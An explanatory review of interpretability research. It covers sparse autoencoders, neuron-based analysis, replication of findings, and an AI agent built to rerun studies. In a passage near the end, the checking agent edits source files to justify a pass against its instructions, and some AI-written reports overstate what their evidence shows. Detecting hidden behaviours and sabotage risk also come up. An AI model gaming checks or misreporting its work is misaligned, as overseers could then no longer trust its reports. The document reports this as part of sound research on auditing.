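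Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other arrangements that would also explain it. Concepts may have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons, as in the toy network from the first section that stored "noun" as (0.5, −3, 2). The network may also store concepts nonlinearly, or build its representations without a separate feature for each concept.

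### Training and labelling

If superposition is right, an SAE should be able to recover the directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, with one entry per latent, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function f sets most entries to zero, and each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

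‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up how active the latents are, and λ determines how much that counts.

Suppose an SAE has already learned the three directions above and receives the activation (1, 0). Setting the latents to (1, 0, 0) reconstructs it perfectly. So does (2, 1, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but the penalty is then 4λ instead of λ. Training therefore favours the sparser description. The formula doesn't depend on what the latents mean or what the model does with the activation, so researchers have to assume that the sparsest description is also the one that uses the model's own concepts.

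Newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps a fixed number for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

An SAE often has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model to label them. It reads the passages that activate a latent most and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". The autointerpretability score measures how well a language model can use that description to predict where the latent is active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 100 passages per latent, half of which activated it, and counted the share of correct predictions. Others use a harder version called fuzzing, in which the language model judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activated the latent. A high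 score means that the label describes when the latent is active, but the score doesn't measure whether the model being studied uses that information.

### The original claim

Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. A human rater scored how well a hypothesis fitted each neuron or latent on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median latent scored 12. The latents included ones for DNA sequences and legal language, and turning a latent up made the model write that kind of text. A model with random weights had clearly lower autointerpretability scores.

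In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they increased this latent's activation, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

These results are good evidence that many latents track recognisable things and can influence what a model writes. They don't show that latents are the units the model computes with, or that an SAE finds most of those units. Neither team claimed to have found them all, but much of the later work required a nearly complete set.

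### SAEs on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison with random weights on much larger models. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Random weights | Replaced every weight with noise, keeping each matrix's mean and variance |
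| Random weights, trained embeddings | The same, but kept the weights that convert words to numbers and back |
| Before training | Used Pythia's own starting weights |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights but replaced every word's embedding with fresh noise each time |

In the noise control, a word such as "bank" gets a different embedding each time it appears, so a latent has nothing consistent to respond to. As expected, fuzzing scores for this control were close to chance. But in the largest model, the scores for the three randomised versions overlapped with those for the trained model. The gap between the randomised and trained versions was wider in the smallest model, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

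The latents themselves were different. For each latent, Heap and colleagues measured how its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t. Measured in bits, the entropy is 0 for a latent that responds only to "bank", and 2 for one that responds equally to four tokens. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. So the SAEs on random networks mostly found latents for one or a few words, which are very easy to label.

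Like a probe, an SAE can pick up information about each word that remains in a random network. Heap and colleagues note that text may suit SAEs especially well because many concepts correspond to rare words. In chess, a concept like a knight fork may not be rare or tied to any one symbol. An earlier study of chess models found that SAEs extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones.

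An average autointerpretability score is therefore poor evidence that the model learned a concept during training. A latent deep in the model that responds to many different words is better evidence, but high entropy alone is not enough, because the noise control had high entropy throughout.

### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations made from known concepts. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the concepts, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right number of active ones. A concept counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity with it above 0.8.

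When all the concepts were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, yet these three designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. In a more realistic version, the most common concepts appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

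An SAE can miss most of the concepts and still reconstruct activations fairly well because some concepts appear much more often than others. The most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of the times any concept is active. Learning a concept that appears once in 300,000 activations improves reconstruction very little, even if it is the concept a safety researcher cares about.

It is less clear how far this carries over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that their test is easier than reality because real concepts are correlated. But their test was also harder in one way, because many concepts were active at once for the number of dimensions. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the interference with a concept of strength 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so if 160 concepts were active at once, the figure would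 be about 0.26. (Nobody knows the real number of active concepts, and 160 is a common setting for SAEs.) The percentages could therefore be quite different in a language model, but an SAE could still reconstruct activations well without recovering the right concepts.

### How random is a nearly random direction?

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs perform on real models when their training is heavily restricted. In their main comparison, each latent's decoder direction started at random, and its cosine similarity to that starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above throughout training. They chose this limit because directions in ordinary SAEs also seemed to stay close to where they started. The tests covered reconstruction, labels, probing, and editing. In the probing task, a single latent had to predict a property such as sentiment. In the editing task, swapping some latents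 between "Paris" and "Tokyo" had to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as which language Parisians speak.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE kept near its random start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

At first sight, learning the directions hardly matters. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point is not random. It can be written as

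d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random start and u is any perpendicular direction of length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training is free to choose u. If u is a concept the model really uses, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with it. By comparison, if we drew 73,728 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, as many as the SAE had latents, the best match with a given concept would be only about 0.09.

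If four latents share u, their learned parts add in full, to 2.4, while their random parts add only partly, to about 1.6. The sum of the four latents can therefore also be compared with the concept, and its cosine is 2.4/√(2.4² + 1.6²), or 0.83.

Because these SAEs could learn a great deal, the versions with components completely fixed at random values are a better test. At the same sparsity, the version with fixed decoder directions explained only 0.58 of the variance, and its editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62 across the denser settings. Learned directions clearly help with reconstruction and editing. They made no difference to probing in at least one setting, where the learned and fixed versions both scored 0.70.

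When only the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, which is what the labels describe. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions instead, only about 30% of latents had an autointerpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE's average score was 0.90. In one probing setting, this version still scored 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance.

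The objection doesn't invalidate the main comparison, though. If latents start in evenly spread random directions and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, a latent could typically reach a cosine of at most about 0.67 with a given concept. That is below the 0.8 standard that the same researchers used for the artificial data. SAEs whose individual latents probably don't match the model's concepts closely can therefore score nearly as well as ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

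### Exceptions that the label hides

A latent can also have a convincing label and still fail to activate on cases that clearly fit it. Chanin and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents that seemed to detect words beginning with a particular letter. A latent for words that start with S might activate on almost all of them but not on "short", because another latent specific to "short" activates instead. They call this feature absorption.

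It follows from the way SAEs are trained. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions p and c, each of length 1, so that the word "short" produces p + c. An SAE can reconstruct this with two latents, each with an activation of 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. Or it can use one latent with the direction (p + c)/√2 and an activation of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has the lower penalty, and it works only if the general "starts with S" latent is inactive. Designs that limit the number of active latents also favor the second option, since it uses one latent instead of two.

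Chanin and colleagues found that changing the SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem. A general latent for deception could similarly fail to activate on particular kinds of deception, and a label based on the passages that activate it most would omit those exceptions.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If latents were the model's own concepts, they should be useful for detecting and controlling those concepts. Several groups tested this in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on latents with ordinary probes in conditions where clean concepts ought to help most, including scarce data, mislabelled examples and a change in the kind of text between training and testing. The latent-based probes sometimes did better on individual datasets. But when the researchers added these probes to a set of ordinary methods and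 chose among all of them without seeing the test results, performance did not consistently improve.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on SAE latents, so the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested steering as well as detection. Subtracting average activations detected concepts better than SAEs did, and prompting the model changed its output more effectively. Chris Potts, a co-author of the benchmark, mentions in *Methodological disaster zone* the broader criticism that advanced interpretability methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

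One likely reason is that an SAE throws information away. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the damage by replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. The model's predictions typically became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting the increase in loss on a linear scale, even though an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

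Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed with Bushnaq but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. Peng and colleagues (2025) later defended SAEs along these lines in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The comparisons above all start with a concept that someone has already named and collected examples of. A probe will usually do better in that case because it can use the whole activation and learns from the labels. An SAE is useful earlier, when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. It produces a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can test the interesting ones with probes, interventions and untrained baselines.

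This defence is convincing, but it gives up most of the original claim. A latent labelled "deception" becomes a reason to investigate, and the evidence that the model represents deception has to come from the later tests. It also leaves SAEs unable to rule anything out. A developer who finds no latent for "this is a test" may have an SAE that missed a rare concept, or one that divided it among several latents. (A second SAE trained from another seed might also give a different list.)

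### Are the neurons legible already?

If an SAE only needs to suggest candidates, the model's own neurons might do that without a second network. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had given up on neurons because they misread the early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence.

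The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The network also appeared to store information about cars across several dog neurons for later layers to use, but Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

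InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. This is good evidence about the retrained network, though it required changing the original one.

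Cammarata gives preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, often with small related offshoots, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and then gained related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. Counting "iy" and "do it yourself" as separate jobs would lower the share with one main job.

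Critics responded that the essay promised too much. Potts called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

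In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage.

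The second result has a familiar weakness, because the other passages were random text, which is easy to tell apart from text about a neuron's topic. In a more demanding test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its stronger activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could have repaired. The description therefore captured much of what the neuron contributed to the rest of the model, at least when the neuron fired strongly.

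inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the 92.2% figure leaves out one expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, which makes the result look less impressive. inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Three other families showed smaller increases. An explanation with 286,000 parts would be too long for anyone to read, even if every neuron had a clear label.

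Whether a neuron has one function can also depend on whether we look at its inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes to the answer both when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs are unrelated, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Looking at outputs, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

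*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Results for SAEs are much the same. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

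Even if a model's neurons are legible, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the main activation passed from layer to layer, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the main activation, so Cammarata's findings about neurons don't directly contradict the assumption behind those SAEs.

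Neurons offer another way to break down the main activation, since each one adds a fixed direction scaled by its activity. In the largest Gemma 3 model, though, that could mean adding up hundreds of thousands of contributions for a single token. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested used 80 to 320 latents at a time, but left part of the activation unexplained.

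## Do the findings hold when the study is repeated?

Researchers can repeat a study by running the same analysis with a new random seed, which shows how much of the result is due to chance. They can also ask the same question about another model to see whether the finding holds beyond the model first studied, or have an independent team redo the work, which may uncover mistakes that the original team missed.

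### The same data, another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same part of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The two runs differed only in the seed that set the SAEs' random starting weights. Each SAE had 32,768 latents.

Latents come in no fixed order, so the researchers paired them one to one across the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

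Some unmatched latents still look interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had an autointerpretability score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Shared latents had better label scores on average, but a convincing label doesn't show that a second run would find the same latent.

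The overlap also depends on the SAE's design and size. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of the standard design, had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that design than with TopK. Adding latents reduced the overlap, which is awkward because people train bigger SAEs hoping to get closer to a complete list of features.

Strict one-to-one matching may exaggerate the disagreement, however. Suppose three latents in one SAE have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another have (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no similarity between them exceeds 0.67, so none of the latents would count as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that in real SAEs, the latents that varied between seeds contributed little to reconstruction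 and clustered in small subspaces that did recur. A claim about such a subspace could hold across seeds even when claims about its individual latents do not.

Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading if they share a random seed. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models with good results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection used in that study had started from the same seed, so the matches probably depend on the shared seed.

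### Would a bigger SAE or more data settle the list?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find all the concepts that smaller ones might miss. They trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, then added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE already has a latent for "blue", adding another puts blue into the reconstruction twice, which raises the error. If the new latent supplies something that was missing, the error falls. Many of the added latents reduced the error, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

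But larger SAEs also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can give every combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards this sparser description, as it does in feature absorption, although "blue square" contains no information beyond "blue" and "square".

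Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and these parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs. This means there is no special reason to regard either the small list or the large one as the model's own. It doesn't show that the model treats Einstein as a combination, since a direction can be close to a sum of others and still work as one unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a final set of units exists, and recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

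More training data helps only partly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK (%) | Shared with the reference, standard design (%) |
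|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

By 25 million tokens, the smaller SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, even though most of their latents were different. So good reconstruction is weak evidence that a particular latent would appear again.

These percentages may be higher than SAEs with different random starting weights would give. In two of the paper's three examples of matched latents, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one example, 1507 in the other). That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights, which would make them more alike.

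Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree under certain conditions, including that the training objective has a single best set of latents and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the objective's many local optima, where training can settle without reaching the best solution. If that is right, more data alone won't make the SAEs agree.

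Even within one SAE, a latent may not respond consistently to the same meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents of TopK SAEs on GPT-2 stayed active when texts were paraphrased. It focused on rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. When the SAE allowed 32 active latents at once, a rare latent that was active on the original text stayed active on the paraphrase 64.5% of the time. With 128 allowed, this fell to 49.7%, although reconstruction improved. Some latents track wording and should switch off, but that doesn't explain why the figure falls as the limit rises. The researchers found that many rare latents rank only just high enough to be active, so a small change in wording can switch them off.

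### Can the benchmarks tell a good SAE from a bad one?

Researchers choose between SAE designs using benchmark scores, which have some random variation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used collection of benchmarks. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same unchanged SAE, so any difference between the scores came from the test.

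If a test's scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of s√2. With s estimated from only five runs, two SAEs tested once each need to differ by about

2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
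|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On the last test, single runs of two SAEs give little evidence that one is better unless it scores nearly twice as high as the other.

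SCR and TPP have worse problems than noise. To compute SCR, researchers train a probe to recognise a profession from examples in which profession and gender always go together, then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears. For TPP, they remove the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and check that probes for other professions still work. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

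Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known concepts. At the standard setting, SCR scored 11 of the 35 higher than a perfect SAE built from the known concepts. With 500 latents removed, SCR scores had a correlation of −0.64 with how well an SAE's directions matched the true concepts. TPP's correlation with that match was about zero at the standard setting, while probing had correlations up to 0.87.

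Some tests also don't measure the decoder, which is half of the SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a Gemma SAE, which ruins its reconstructions. The autointerpretability score stayed at 0.790 and probing accuracy barely changed, but the shuffled SAE failed the tests that use latents to edit activations.

Researchers usually compare similar sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design, with three seeds each, and measured them repeatedly during training. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants better than chance. Four of these measure reconstruction, two are versions of the probing test with 113 datasets, and one measures whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged. On several of the other metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

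Different metrics also ranked SAEs differently. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four SAEs chosen to be very different, and 0.08 for the similar variants. The variants may be almost equally good, in which case we shouldn't expect a metric to separate them. But then a paper that reports one run on one metric could present a variant as the best when it isn't meaningfully better than the others. The audit of real SAEs during training covered only one language model, Gemma-2-2B.

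### What carries over to another model?

Researchers who find a mechanism in one model usually hope that other models have it too. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that "the same mechanism" could mean several things. Parts of two models might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights. A finding can carry over in some of these respects but not others.

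Trott tested this on attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Some heads attend mainly to the previous token. A head's score for this is

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1),

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to the token just before it, and the sum starts at the second token. In a four-token sentence with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, the score is 0.9.

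Trott examined nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that heads attending to the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' locations varied more, especially between models of different sizes. So the claim that Pythia models learn to attend to the previous token early in training holds across seeds and sizes much better than a claim about a particular layer. This is an easy case, though, because the models had similar designs and the same training data, and Trott measured where heads attend without testing what the rest of the model does with the result.

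### Redoing a study with the original code

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeats a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues, using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". Ortu and colleagues had concluded that a few attention heads largely determine which it does, mostly by promoting or suppressing the copying.

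The Amsterdam team repaired the original code and found a mistake in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that each model predicted correctly without the misleading first sentence. But GPT-2 Small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B's was correct for 9,137. After the team filtered the prompts properly, it reproduced the main findings in both models. When it multiplied two GPT-2 heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of factual answers rose from 5% to 46%.

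The finding proved less general than it had seemed:

- **Another model.** In Llama 3.1 8B, similar changes to the most influential heads raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The work may be spread over more heads there, or the method for finding the heads may work less well on that model.
- **Another wording.** When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the factual answer about half the time without any change to its heads.
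- **Other subjects.** Over half of the prompts concerned vehicles or computers, where the name of the product often includes the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other subject areas, GPT-2 still usually copied the false answer after the change.

The last result also undermines part of the explanation. Ortu and colleagues reported that factual information appears where the model processes the subject of the sentence, but this may be largely because the subject includes the word "Honda".

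### Does Claude plan its rhymes?

The original team's code was available for that replication. Outsiders have access to much less when a developer studies its own private model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and studied how it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A model could select "rabbit" before it starts the line or only when it reaches the last word.

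The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but has latents that can contribute to several layers at once. Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these latents and injected one for "green", the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a new word there made the line end with that word 70% of the time. This is good evidence of planning, because the intervention changed a word that came several words later. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

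In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested how far the result extends, using four open models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters and six public transcoders. Jacopin used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help with drafting and the analysis scripts, but takes responsibility for the experiments and conclusions. The study splits the original finding into three claims.

| Claim | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Small open models |
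|---|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one position | Yes | Yes |
| That position is the line break | Yes | No, it is at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme |
| Latents for the planned word are active at the line break | Yes, in about half of the poems | Not found |

The effect at a single position appeared again in all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme that Jacopin tested, but it was strong enough to change the text in only two. A model that improvises would show the same pattern, because pushing towards a word works best just before the model produces it. Random latents also had their greatest effect at that point, though it was much weaker. A graph with one sharp peak is therefore evidence of planning only if the peak is in the right place.

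Jacopin did not find the latents that should have represented the plan. He checked every latent that was active at the line break, and those pointing to rhyming words were no more common there than in the middle of a line. In another test, the prompt ended at the line break and the model had to write the whole line. Injecting "around" into Gemma 2 2B made the model start 703 of 720 lines with that word, but did not change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", as the original poem required.

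Jacopin found no sound evidence that the intervention had redirected the rhyme. The simplest count showed a nominally significant rise in lines ending in the injected rhyme, from 21 to 38 out of 720, but many of these lines already contained the injected word before the end. With those lines excluded, the count fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin chose this correction after seeing the data, but five other ways of counting didn't give sound evidence of redirection either.

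All of these tests rely on the transcoders, which may have missed the relevant latents. Jacopin therefore also patched whole activations between two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Copying the activations at the line break from one poem to the other, at every layer, produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained information about the last word that Gemma did not use to choose the next rhyme.

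### Why small models leave the question open

These results don't refute the claim about Claude, because the open models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller by Jacopin's estimate, and planning may appear only in larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reported rhyme planning in Qwen3 models that grew stronger with size, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The small models also rhymed unreliably. They never rhymed without rhyming examples in the prompt, and the best rate with suitable examples was 78%. The patching test was usable only on Gemma, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on the poems the test required.

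The method for finding latents also differed. Anthropic's researchers started from a finished line and traced which latents had contributed to it. Jacopin had no tools for doing this with the open transcoders, and instead searched for latents that push the model towards rhyming words. That search favours latents that produce a word immediately over those that store it for later.

Some of the missing details could have changed the result. Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they intervened, and the best strength in Jacopin's tests varied by a factor of 25. In one small model, injecting a different latent changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Jacopin also found an error in an earlier analysis, which had read activations from the wrong place and reported active rhyme latents where the correct values were exactly zero.

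The planning claim therefore has good evidence from one private model, some support from medium-sized open models and none from these small ones. Only Anthropic can repeat the original experiment exactly.

### Running the code instead of reading the paper

Few reviewers have time to rerun experiments like these. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to do it for interpretability research. The agent runs the code, tries to reproduce the results without seeing the original report, and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data.

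One study checked 30 pieces of research for reproducibility and coherence. AI agents had carried out and written up 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten exploring open questions. The other ten were published projects by human researchers. Over 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure, such as a conclusion that did not match the results.

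A project failed if it missed any item on the checklist in any of three runs, and problems such as a missing software package or redundant code counted as misses. The 90% figure is therefore not the share of findings that were false. AI agents produced two-thirds of the projects, so the figure is also not an estimate for published research.

Some of the failures were serious, however. One report written by an AI agent said its evidence "strongly supports" its account of how GPT-2 picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. But the components it identified retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so on their own they favoured the wrong name. Another AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it came from only the first 20 examples; the full dataset gave 0.72. Among the human projects, one lacked the code for its probing analysis and for its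 tests against attacks, and another included a notebook file that would not open.

Three of the researchers checked the same projects by hand, one person per project. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems they identified, plus 51 that they had missed. One of the 20 problems that only people noticed was an AI-written report presenting a figure from a single translation task as an overall result. Agreement with the human checkers was above 80%, but averaged about 45% for versions of the agent that could not run the code.

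The checking agent needed supervision too. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Its tests on new models were occasionally shallow. They confirmed only that early layers played a similar role, and the human checkers did not accept this as evidence that a finding generalises.

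## What do AI developers conclude from internal findings?

Anthropic publishes two kinds of document that use evidence from inside its models to inform safety decisions. A system card accompanies each new model and describes how the model performed in testing. A risk report covers the company's models as a whole and estimates how likely they are to contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research.

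### How much weight the risk reports give it

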